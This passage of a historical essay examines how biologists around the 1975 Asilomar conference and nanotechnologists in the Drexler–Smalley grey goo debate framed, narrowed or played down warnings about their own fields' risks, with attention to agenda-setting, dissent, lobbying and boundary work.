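In 2004 Berg wrote that by being open, "first and foremost, we gained the public's trust", because the people calling attention to the risks were the ones with every reason to want to be left alone. This plausibly explains why people believe warnings that go against the speaker's own interests, but he was looking back after thirty years, and a later benefit is poor evidence of what anyone wanted at the time. He was less sure in March 1977, during the legislative fight that followed the conference. When the journalist Jim Lehrer asked whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said it had been right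 at the time but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

### Rules for accidents

The organizers stayed up through the last night drafting a statement proposing that work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four tiers, each with stricter containment than the one below. For example, they considered putting frog genes into a bacterium relatively innocuous, but placed putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus near the top. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the facilities then available.

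The scheme had two parts, physical barriers and "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too crippled to survive if they escaped. Brenner promoted biological containment, and it appealed to the scientists because it turned an argument about danger into a genetics problem they knew how to work on. One group stayed up late on the second night designing a safer virus.

Containment is a good way to stop a microbe from escaping a laboratory, but it doesn't protect against a government that wants to use the microbe as a weapon, and it doesn't help settle whether anyone should alter human genes.

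### Weapons and human genetic engineering

Baltimore announced at the opening session that the conference would not discuss either subject. He said human genetic engineering was full of values and political motives, which would confuse the technical discussion of hazards.

People had been debating the genetic engineering of humans for more than a decade before the Asilomar conference. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces the debate to the late 1950s and 1960s, when eminent biologists were predicting that science would remake humanity. The geneticist Hermann Muller looked forward to copying outstanding people by putting the nuclei of their cells into human eggs. Joshua Lederberg, who contributed to the same utopian discussion, was at Asilomar. On Brandt's account, the conference narrowed the debate to laboratory risk and regulation, but the public did not forget the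 earlier predictions. In the late 1970s, molecular biologists complained that fears about engineered humans were fanciful, although people were often repeating what scientists had once told them.

Biologists concentrated on accidents in their own laboratories, a core risk, rather than on germ warfare. That choice is harder to explain if the organizers were only protecting their field, because germ warfare was a separable risk, like autonomous weapons, and should have been easy for biologists to condemn.

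Berg explained that the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. Governments were also already dealing with it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. Still, one of the conference's working groups wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest hazard of all and called for a treaty to prohibit them. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the convention would cover weapons made with recombinant DNA.

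Whether biologists could settle a matter among themselves predicts what went on the agenda better than the distinction between separable and core risks does. They could design a safer laboratory themselves, but they would have had to defer to diplomats on weapons and to almost everyone else on human genetic engineering. Choosing an agenda this way keeps authority inside the field, whether or not anyone intends it to.

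### Who took part, and what happened to dissent

Berg drew up the final invitation list, and nearly everyone on it was a molecular biologist or worked in a closely related field. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* is a social history of the controversy, complained that most participants came from disciplines that stood to gain from the research. Few people came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemic disease. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little.

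The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organizers handed out copies on the third morning, but the conference never formally discussed it. Berg had invited the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who helped write the letter, but he did not come. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. Berg thought their presence kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists", though reporters can watch a decision without taking part in it.

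The organizers at first planned to avoid a vote on their statement by presenting it to the Academy as their own report, which they were entitled to do. One of them admitted afterwards that they expected to lose a vote. On the last morning Brenner forced one by asking for a show of hands, and only four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen said later that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. He was complaining about pressure in favour of caution, and the opposition that the organizers feared probably came largely from colleagues who found the rules too strict. If so, avoiding a vote would have protected the restrictions rather than the research.

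The organizers' treatment of the plasmid working group is the clearest sign in the episode that concern for the field's autonomy kept something out of print. The group had written the conference's longest and most detailed report, and its members felt that the organizers had largely ignored it. Their chairman, Richard Novick, pressed for the report to be published in full. The organizers refused because, according to Krimsky, they were afraid it would look like a minority report, and a visible split might have encouraged outsiders to take over.

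Even so, the organizers had already decided in September 1974 not to publish the proceedings, because of the work involved. One member of the group, Stanley Falkow, was also angry that the strictest prohibitions seemed to fall on people who worked with microorganisms, so the group's grievance was not simply that the rules were too weak. The NIH's advisory committee did later use the report as a template.

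Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, also dissented. He refused to sign his working group's report, which would have let most experiments with animal viruses go ahead under existing cancer-research guidelines. He attached a page arguing that these experiments should wait until researchers had developed safer carriers for the DNA. The next day the group issued an amended, unanimous report that endorsed biological as well as physical containment. Participants at the conference evidently found calls for better containment easier to accept than demands, like that of Science for the People, that somebody else should decide.

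### Was the narrow agenda necessary?

Berg and Baltimore have both said that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They compare it with similar meetings on embryonic stem cells, which made no progress because the participants disagreed about when life begins, and no experiment could settle that. If the 1975 meeting had also covered human genetic engineering, it might have ended after four days with no safety rules. Berg also argued that the excluded subjects were still far off, and that others could deal with them when they became pressing.

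Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright thought the conference gave up too much by limiting its discussion to the hazards of experiments. Krimsky argued that policy had to take more than these hazards into account, so a conference that ignored deliberate misuse and commercial applications could supply only part of what was needed. Wright argued that treating the issue as technical reflected the interests of elite scientists and industry, and set a pattern in which biomedical researchers would be at the centre of later decisions. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, had made a similar objection directly to the scientists, telling them that weighing the risks of experiments against the benefits was "a social decision", which their group was not competent to make.

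The organizers' defence is convincing about the topics but much less so about the guests. Specialists in infectious disease or occupational health would have suited a strictly technical agenda, and would have known more than most of those present about how microbes infect people. Krimsky suggested asking professional associations to nominate such experts, and inviting papers from anyone with something to say about the risks. He conceded that the organizers might then have lost control of the issues, and believed that keeping control was their main concern. They may also just have invited people they knew.

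### What nearly went unsaid

Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA despite their concern for the field. That concern had more effect afterwards, on how broadly they defined the problem and who got to judge it. The first people to speak up either had little to lose, like Pollack, or were willing to accept a personal loss, like Mertz. Once they had spoken, everyone else's interests began to influence the discussion.

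Some early warnings, however, were written but never published. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reports that Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers of some of these experiments but never sent it. In 1973 Cohen and Boyer added a sentence to a paper on toad DNA saying that researchers should carefully consider the possible hazards of such work. They removed it after a reviewer called it "ridiculous" because they had no information about any danger. The reviewer may only have been applying the usual standard that scientists should not assert what they can't support, but that standard tends to remove early warnings whatever anyone's motives are.

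In this case other people published the warning within a year or so. If nobody had, there would have been no conference for historians to study. A famous episode like Asilomar is therefore bound to make scientists look more willing to speak up than they may usually be.

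## How the threat of legislation changed biologists' account of the risks

Biologists left Asilomar expecting the NIH to write detailed rules, and the agency issued them in June 1976. The guidelines bound the scientists it funded and set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, which was little more than careful bench work, to P4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous germs. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting the day the guidelines came out about banning all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT.

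Over the next three years, several of the people who had raised the alarm in 1974 told politicians that it had been exaggerated. They have mostly turned out to be right. But they were trying to stop a law at the time, and some of them sounded certain before anyone had done the most direct experiment to test the risks.

### Local bans and federal bills

Cambridge agreed on a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work while a citizens' board looked into it, and other cities had similar arguments. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a restriction of academic freedom, after what Xconomy calls "furious lobbying" by biologists such as Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* described two federal bills, one with fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other with fines of up to $50,000. The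 secretary of health, education and welfare would write the regulations, advised by a 17-member committee on which DNA researchers would be a minority.

Legislators had a sensible reason to step in, because the NIH guidelines did not bind companies or anyone else who paid for their own experiments. Paul Berg agreed that this was a gap, and in February 1977 he told the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, that all recombinant DNA research should follow the guidelines. He suggested that companies file their experimental plans before they could apply for patents or win government contracts. But he could not accept licences, inspectors, lawsuits and prison terms. He thought the bills were potentially more hazardous to the nation than the experiments, because they would use up scarce research money and might deter the best young scientists from entering the field. He also feared they were the start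 of "a war on science".

These worries are about money, recruits and freedom, so Berg was openly defending his field's interests. He also thought that patients would lose out if the research slowed, and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it.

Other biologists worried about the precedent. Charles Yanofsky, a Stanford geneticist, asked for all restrictions on the lowest-risk experiments to be removed. Yanofsky (1977) told Fredrickson that thirty years of genetic research on viruses, bacteria, yeasts and molds had not, to his knowledge, produced a single new pathogen. In the same letter he warned that unless the NIH relented, "all biological research will shortly be judged potentially hazardous", and he cited a California bill that he thought would control all of it. Yanofsky evidently saw no conflict between arguing from the safety record, which did not depend on the threat of legislation,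 and arguing from the consequences for the field.

Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's recombinant DNA advisory committee and directed a research institute owned by the drug company Roche, warned that if scientists let outsiders question their work on DNA, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) quoted him in the magazine of Science for the People, which had good reason to pick out an unflattering remark. Even so, the remark is about who should control the research, not whether the experiments were safe.

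Fredrickson had to administer the safety guidelines and also look after the research they restricted. In a private letter to someone who had written to Senator Alan Cranston, he lamented the damage that a "hurricane of political action" was likely to do to science and, in the long run, to the public interest. He praised the letter to Cranston and urged its writer to lobby further.

### What Berg and Watson said

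Berg's public position changed gradually. In July 1976, two years after the letter that called for the moratorium, Berg (1976) told Cambridge's mayor and council that the extent and certainty of the risks were "largely conjectural". He also said the new guidelines were stricter than any scientific evidence required. He asked the council to help monitor compliance instead of banning the work, but he compared the critics to "self-appointed vigilante groups".

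By January 1979 he was telling a senator that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any federal, state or local law regulating the research. He now believed society had more to fear from government intrusion into science than from recombinant DNA. He complained that local committees took months to review experiments they barely understood, and that some leading Americans were moving their work abroad. He also denied that the signatories of 1974 had been convinced of imminent danger. He said they had thought somebody should examine the question before the research went ahead at full speed. This fairly describes what they had written.

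James Watson changed sides sooner and attacked his opponents more harshly. He signed the 1974 letter but voted against the Asilomar statement seven months later. By the spring of 1977, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he was calling the critics "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents". They included George Wald, a fellow Nobel laureate who had supported efforts to ban the research at Harvard.

Watson turned against the restrictions two years before Congress took up the bills, so the bills can't explain his change of mind. At Asilomar, fear of legislation had pushed scientists towards accepting rules. The bills may have changed how many scientists spoke up and how sure they sounded.

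### Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot

Most of the reassurance depended on one strain of bacteria, *E. coli* K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories around the world ever since. Decades in the laboratory had left it badly suited to the human gut, and if it couldn't survive there, the genes scientists put into it mattered much less.

Susan Wright gave the most sceptical account of how scientists came to agree that the danger was small. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argued that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public ended the controversy by pressing their interests, without anyone having resolved the technical problems. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she paid particular attention to three meetings in Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot.

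The NIH held the first meeting on 31 August 1976 in Bethesda, Maryland, with specialists in gut bacteria and no audience. According to Wright, the specialists readily agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic, but they were less sure that it could not harm a laboratory worker or pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. Some still wanted to put the epidemic argument first in public, because epidemics were what people feared. This can mislead people if they think the argument also settles the other risks, although answering their worst fear first is not dishonest in itself.

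A larger meeting followed in June 1977 at Falmouth, Massachusetts. On 14 July its chairman, the infectious-disease specialist Sherwood Gorbach, sent Fredrickson a summary reporting unanimous agreement that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Jonathan King and Richard Goldstein, two biologists who had taken part, objected that the participants had reached no such agreement about whether K-12 could pass its DNA to wild strains. The proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with Escherichia coli K12*, did not come out until 1978, so during the fight over the bills in the autumn of 1977 people could quote the summary but could not check it against a published record.

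The third meeting, at Ascot in England in January 1978, dealt with viruses. Its participants concluded that putting a virus's DNA into K-12 was generally no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH published their report that March and relaxed its guidelines in December.

### A letter to stop a law

The correspondence of the scientists who opposed the bills shows how they used the Falmouth consensus. In September 1977 Berg was drafting a joint public letter, using ideas from Cohen and Hogness. He sent four versions to Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins, who had also signed the 1974 letter. Zinder wanted to wait until the controversy had subsided somewhat.

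Berg (1977) told Nathans he had just heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing his bill. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had "reluctantly" supported legislation, but Berg thought it might be changing its mind. If scientists could get the committee to oppose a law, the leading House sponsor might back off too. He wrote that the matter might then be dropped "and our public statement would be unnecessary".

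That sentence is good evidence that Berg wanted the statement mainly for lobbying on Kennedy's bill, since any public misunderstanding of the risk would have needed correcting with or without a bill. But lobbying with a statement you believe is ordinary politics, and Berg's private letters show no sign that he thought the research more dangerous than he said in public.

The successive versions also grew more confident:

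- In Berg (1977), *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, the scientists' original concern was "premature, and probably, unwarranted". Experts saw "little or no likelihood" that K-12 could become infectious, and Berg admitted that more experiments were needed on how a wider variety of altered organisms would survive.
- In October 1977, in a letter of his own against one of the House bills, Berg wrote that K-12 "cannot be transformed" into an infectious or pathogenic organism.
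- By early 1978 the joint letter described the signatories' earlier fears as "exaggerated and unwarranted", and the admission about further experiments had gone.

The Falmouth summary was about epidemics, but Berg's versions covered any infectious or pathogenic organism. That claim is much broader, because a germ can make one laboratory worker ill without ever spreading. Berg may have had other evidence for it. He had also told Nathans in September that he wanted something shorter, less ponderous and "perhaps, more positive", and people shortening a letter usually cut the qualifications first. But the legislators who read the shorter version would not have known that the Falmouth summary was only about epidemics.

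In February, Nathans (1978) agreed that it was "timely to express our views publicly" and mentioned that two congressmen had drafted a new bill. He questioned two of the scientific claims, including whether anyone had isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin, and suggested cutting a reference to public anxiety. He and his colleagues were checking one another's facts as well as their tone. In the end, Congress passed none of the bills.

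The early 1978 version also relied on the fact that more than 250 investigations had produced no sign of harm, which was a much weaker argument than the biology of K-12. If one project in a thousand caused a detectable accident, the chance of seeing none in 250 projects would be 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. A clean record of that length would therefore rule out frequent accidents but provide little evidence against rare ones, and people had been worried about a rare disaster.

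### The polyoma experiment

The original scare of 1971 was that gut bacteria might spread a tumour virus, and the NIH eventually tested a very similar scenario. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the complete DNA of polyoma virus into K-12. Polyoma infects mice at very low doses and can cause tumours in young rodents, so the experiment was designed to give bacteria a good chance of delivering a working tumour virus to an animal. The team fed the bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection.

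The mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some mice became infected when injected with recombinant material containing two joined copies of the viral DNA, but this material was far less infectious than polyoma virus itself. The team reported these results in 1979 and took them as reassuring. In *Nature* that December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had settled the matter. Goldstein, who by then sat on the NIH's advisory committee, thought the results suggested danger.

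Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. K-12 with polyoma DNA in it is safer than polyoma virus, so a laboratory that already handles the virus takes on little extra risk. But the modified K-12 is less safe than ordinary K-12, and someone deciding whether to let thousands of laboratories splice any DNA they like into bacteria might reasonably care about that difference. Even so, the route that had frightened people in 1971, from the gut into the body, was the one that failed to cause infection.

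Berg and his colleagues can't have been relying on these results, because they were calling their earlier fears unwarranted in September 1977, more than a year earlier.

The scientists were only partly responsible for the delay. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for the polyoma work, and opponents went to court to stop the work. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". He had a point, since scientists could not provide the evidence of safety that critics demanded if those critics also blocked the experiment needed to produce it.

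### Were the biologists right?

No hazard unique to recombinant DNA has appeared in the half century since, and drug companies have used the method to make insulin and many other medicines. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, accepted that the research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. He still thought the early caution was prudent given what anyone knew in 1973 or 1975, and estimated that it had caused at most two or three years of delay.

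The simplest explanation for the change in what scientists said is that they learned more. Specialists in infectious disease, who had largely been left out of the Asilomar conference, explained how hard it is for a microbe to cause disease. Researchers found signs that genes already move between species in nature. Hundreds of laboratories used the technique without apparent trouble. All of this would have made an honest person with no stake in the field less worried.

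Berg later gave another reason, unrelated to politics. He said the signatories had imagined people using many strains of *E. coli*, some of which could live in the gut, and plasmids that could spread between bacteria. They had not known that nearly everyone would adopt K-12 and plasmids that don't spread. This is a good reason to worry less, but scientists had adopted the safer materials partly because of the guidelines, so the warning that later seemed foolish had itself helped make the work safer. Berg's reason also supports relaxing the rules for K-12 much better than it supports having no rules.

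New evidence and the wish to avoid a law arose together and pushed biologists' account of the risks in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The evidence probably explains most of the change in what scientists believed, but the threat of legislation better explains when they spoke, what they emphasized, and why they dropped their caveats. Wright's claim that interests settled the matter seems too strong if it means that the evidence was irrelevant.

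### Patents and companies

Biologists may also have had a financial motive, because a valuable industry was growing out of the same experiments. By August 1976, Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a method of making recombinant DNA that their scientists had invented with an NIH grant (Fredrickson 1976). Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, helped start Genentech that year and kept his university post. Park and Thacher reported that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. A few years later, Time cited a forecast that recombinant drugs alone would be worth at least $3 billion a year by 1990.

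Some of the people following the bills were interested in patents. Fornell (1977), who administered patents at the University of Minnesota, thanked a government patent lawyer for keeping him informed about the politics. He found it hard to know "on which author's bill" to spend his efforts.

Scientists would usually oppose legislation whether they wanted to protect future profits or their field. The two motives would lead to different positions on rules that restricted companies but spared universities. Berg proposed such a rule in February 1977, which would have required firms to file their plans before they could get patents. He probably wouldn't have suggested this if he had been thinking mainly of future profits, so at this stage he seems to have been defending academic science. In 1980 he, Yanofsky and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg helped found the biotechnology company DNAX. All three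 had a financial interest from then on, but that is poor evidence of their motives in letters written three years earlier.

The boundary became harder to draw after 1979, as companies began bringing their own projects to the NIH committee. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to abolish the committee or make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

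### Would the process have caught a real danger?

A biased process can easily reach the right answer. If nine out of ten new techniques are harmless, a panel that calls every technique harmless without examining any of them will be right nine times out of ten. To judge a panel, we need to know what it would have said about a dangerous technique. We can't learn that from the case of recombinant DNA, because the technique was apparently harmless.

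The biologists of the 1970s investigated the risks. They held workshops, ran the polyoma experiment and published results that critics could use against them. Stuart Levy, for example, found that bacteria deliberately weakened by mutations survived in people at higher levels than predicted. An NIH committee paid for that study, which it would not have done if it had simply wanted to reassure everyone.

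In September 1979 the committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines. In December Goldstein objected that important questions raised at Falmouth were still open, and that Levy had not yet tested whether crippled strains could pass DNA to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. He also complained of an organized letter-writing campaign for exemptions and blamed the self-interest of a minority of scientists. Goldstein had opposed most of his colleagues for years, and no harm came of the exemption, but he was right that nobody had done the DNA-transfer tests before the committee voted.

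He had a more specific complaint about the committee's meeting earlier that month. The members had spent much of a morning on a proposal to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth virus, which devastates cattle, at a high-security laboratory on Plum Island, New York, and ship them to Genentech's ordinary laboratory near San Francisco. They heard that the country's last outbreak had been in 1929. There had been another the year before the meeting, right beside the Plum Island laboratory, and all the animals in the area had to be slaughtered. According to Goldstein, none of the experts involved in the proposal mentioned it. The members learned of it after they had voted, from Sheldon Krimsky, who was not a biologist.

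## How nanotechnologists distanced themselves from warnings about self-replicating machines

The best-known warning about nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler, who had made the word famous. He warned about self-replicating machines that nobody had built and most nanotechnologists had no plans to build, whereas the biologists of the 1970s had argued about a technique that already worked.

### Assemblers and grey goo

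In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid, where they meet through random collisions. With an assembler, a computer would control which molecules met and where, so people could build almost any stable structure. Drexler expected assemblers to make products without pollution and to greatly extend human life.

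One assembler could build only something tiny, so building anything large would take vast numbers of them. Drexler's original solution was for assemblers to make more assemblers. This also created the danger, because a machine that could copy itself using ordinary matter outdoors might keep doubling in number. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

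The timescale is arithmetically plausible. A machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need roughly 100 doublings to match the mass of every living thing on Earth. At one doubling an hour, that takes a little over four days. But this holds only if the machines never run short of energy or materials, and the calculation is not evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

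Drexler wanted research on assemblers to continue. He thought they were inevitable and later argued that, because they could be abused, the United States and its allies had to pursue the research vigorously. His warning therefore also supported funding for his own proposal.

### Sharing a name

Meanwhile, other scientists were learning to study and arrange matter at the same tiny scale, and they also called this nanotechnology. Most of their work had little to do with assemblers. By 2004 it had produced better sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Drexler started calling his own proposal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

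Governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology by then. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, reported that annual American spending had risen from £268 million in 1997 to £374 million in 2002, and Japanese spending from £74 million to £465 million. The Physics World editorial *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) admitted that scientists of all sorts had been happy to put the "nanotech" label on grant proposals when they wanted some of this money.

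The nanotechnology label also linked these researchers to Drexler's warning. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about self-replicating machines running out of control, and in 2002 Michael Crichton used a similar idea in his thriller *Prey*. *Physics World* told researchers not to expect the public to distinguish between types of nanotechnology, however different they were. Tirole's model of collective reputation describes this situation, except that many of these researchers had chosen to join the group.

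The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative tried to maintain excitement about nanotechnology while leaving out assemblers. According to Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005), official documents included visions of invisible aircraft and smokeless industry but distanced the programme from Drexler's agenda. Toumey thought this protected the programme from accusations of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies.

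Nanotechnology's supporters were also inconsistent about how new it was. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, argued that they tried "to have it both ways", calling it both revolutionary and ordinary. According to Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, the national programme promised the "next industrial revolution", while social scientists regularly heard nanoscientists say that the field was not new enough to need special study. Different people may have made these claims, so individual scientists were not necessarily contradicting themselves, but the field benefited from both descriptions.

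### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to mark some people or ideas as outside real science. Boundary work can protect a field's authority and funding whether or not the excluded idea has merit. Critics have accused AI researchers of using it against warnings about advanced AI.

Ridicule is the easiest form of distancing to recognize. Toumey cites a 1996 profile in *Scientific American* that portrayed Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics. In 2004 Mark Modzelewski, president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, mocked "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers and other denizens of their mom's basements". Neither description has any bearing on whether an assembler would work.

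Drexler also did boundary work, presenting molecular manufacturing as the original nanotechnology and complaining that the word had come to cover almost unrelated research. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that journalists and editors also took part by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing views. Their main example is a debate between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley.

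### Smalley's chemistry

Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of the national programme. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. An assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers would not fit in the space because they would themselves be made of atoms. An atom would also bond to the finger holding it, so the finger could not release it.

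Drexler replied in an open letter. On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it with three further letters between the two men. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machinery) do without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. Known enzymes work in water, and living things that depend on them can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that assemblers working in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and that if they didn't need water, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

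Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum-like setting, and holding each molecule in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the many atoms involved have to move in a coordinated way that a simple robot arm can't control. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

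This last objection is much better than the one about fingers because it applies to what Drexler actually proposed. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains answers to it, but they are calculations, and neither man could cite an experiment that settled the matter.

### Frightened children

Smalley ended his final letter by describing a recent talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating machines were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help reassure the children.

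Children's fear is a reason to correct a false story, but it does not affect whether the story is false. Smalley, however, had first given chemical reasons for rejecting it, so he was not relying on emotion alone.

Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the letters by writing that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific" and that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. That is a journalist's paraphrase, but Drexler's open letter quoted Smalley as saying that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the national programme should go forward. Smalley was openly concerned about support for the field, but this does not show that he doubted his own chemical arguments.

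Drexler also appealed to the field's interests. He warned that trying to calm the public "through false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". He was right that a field can lose credibility by making false promises of safety. But his warning applied only if the reassurance was false, which was the point in dispute. A scientist who sincerely thought assemblers were impossible would see no such risk in saying so.

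### The study that Congress dropped

Drexler wanted an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and Congress nearly ordered one. An early version of a 2003 bill to fund nanotechnology called for a study of molecular manufacturing's technical merits and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda. The final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process scientists already knew worked, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without anyone positioning them.

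Adam Keiper, who was sympathetic to Drexler, reported in The New Atlantis in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance represented companies, so its motive may have been commercial, and its members may also have thought the study a waste of money. But Keiper made the fair point that people who considered Drexler's ideas fantasies should have welcomed a chance to disprove them.

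The president signed the law two days after the magazine printed the Drexler–Smalley letters, so their publication came too late to influence its wording. The law authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. It also called for advice on the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, but not on whether such machines could be built.

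The review committee considered molecular manufacturing anyway. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reports that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and range of reactions such systems might achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and favoured funding experiments that could test the theory.

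This supported neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's confidence. It also did little to change what the government funded. Three years later, Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments the committee had recommended.

### Drexler gives up grey goo

By then Drexler had himself dropped the warning about grey goo. In the 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix, a researcher at an organization that studied molecular manufacturing, argued that such manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. A desktop factory full of tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient. It could make parts for another factory, but it could not move around and consume the natural environment. So nobody would have a good reason to do the difficult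 engineering needed for a runaway replicator.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he maintained that it was consistent with the laws of physics. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. He regretted the catchy name, and wished he had sooner described a bulky machine with "small rubber feet" that was no more mobile than a printer. He now thought the chief danger was how people would deliberately use the technology, for example in military competition.

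Drexler also had a field to protect. The grey goo scenario had made molecular manufacturing hard to fund and exposed it to ridicule, and he abandoned the scenario months after Congress dropped the study. But *Nanosystems* had described factories in 1992, which supports his statement that researchers began abandoning small self-replicating machines well before then. The change in design was probably genuine, but the bad publicity gave him a reason to draw attention to it.

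Other supporters of molecular manufacturing also distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, wrote that the technology posed "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident, which was a very strong claim about machines that did not exist. He added that people could not ignore the possibility of someone making grey goo on purpose.

### Nanophobia-phobia

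Many nanotechnologists expected the public to turn against them as Europeans had turned against genetically modified food. Arie Rip, who studied science and technology at the University of Twente, thought they were exaggerating. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he described several beliefs that guided people in the field although nobody had checked them systematically. One was that the public first says "wow" to a new technology and then "yuck". Rip objected that genetic engineering did not fit this pattern because people had criticized it from the beginning.

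Rip used the term "nanophobia-phobia" for an excessive fear that the public would fear nanotechnology. In *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, the physicist Richard Jones thought Rip's most telling example was insiders' widespread worry that a film of *Prey* would cause a major backlash. *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) reports that Rip had seen something similar among chemists. His 1982 studies showed that the public was less positive about chemistry than chemists were, but much less hostile than chemists supposed.

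Surveys mostly support Rip. Mody cites one in which people who knew *Prey* had more positive views of nanotechnology than those who did not, but were somewhat less willing to trust business leaders to minimize the risks. The book may not have caused the more positive views, since people who like technology may be more likely to read thrillers about it. Most Americans and Europeans had heard little about nanotechnology, but had a positive or neutral view of it. Only about half of newspaper and magazine articles about nanotechnology mentioned its effects on society, and among those, favourable coverage outweighed unfavourable by more than three to one.

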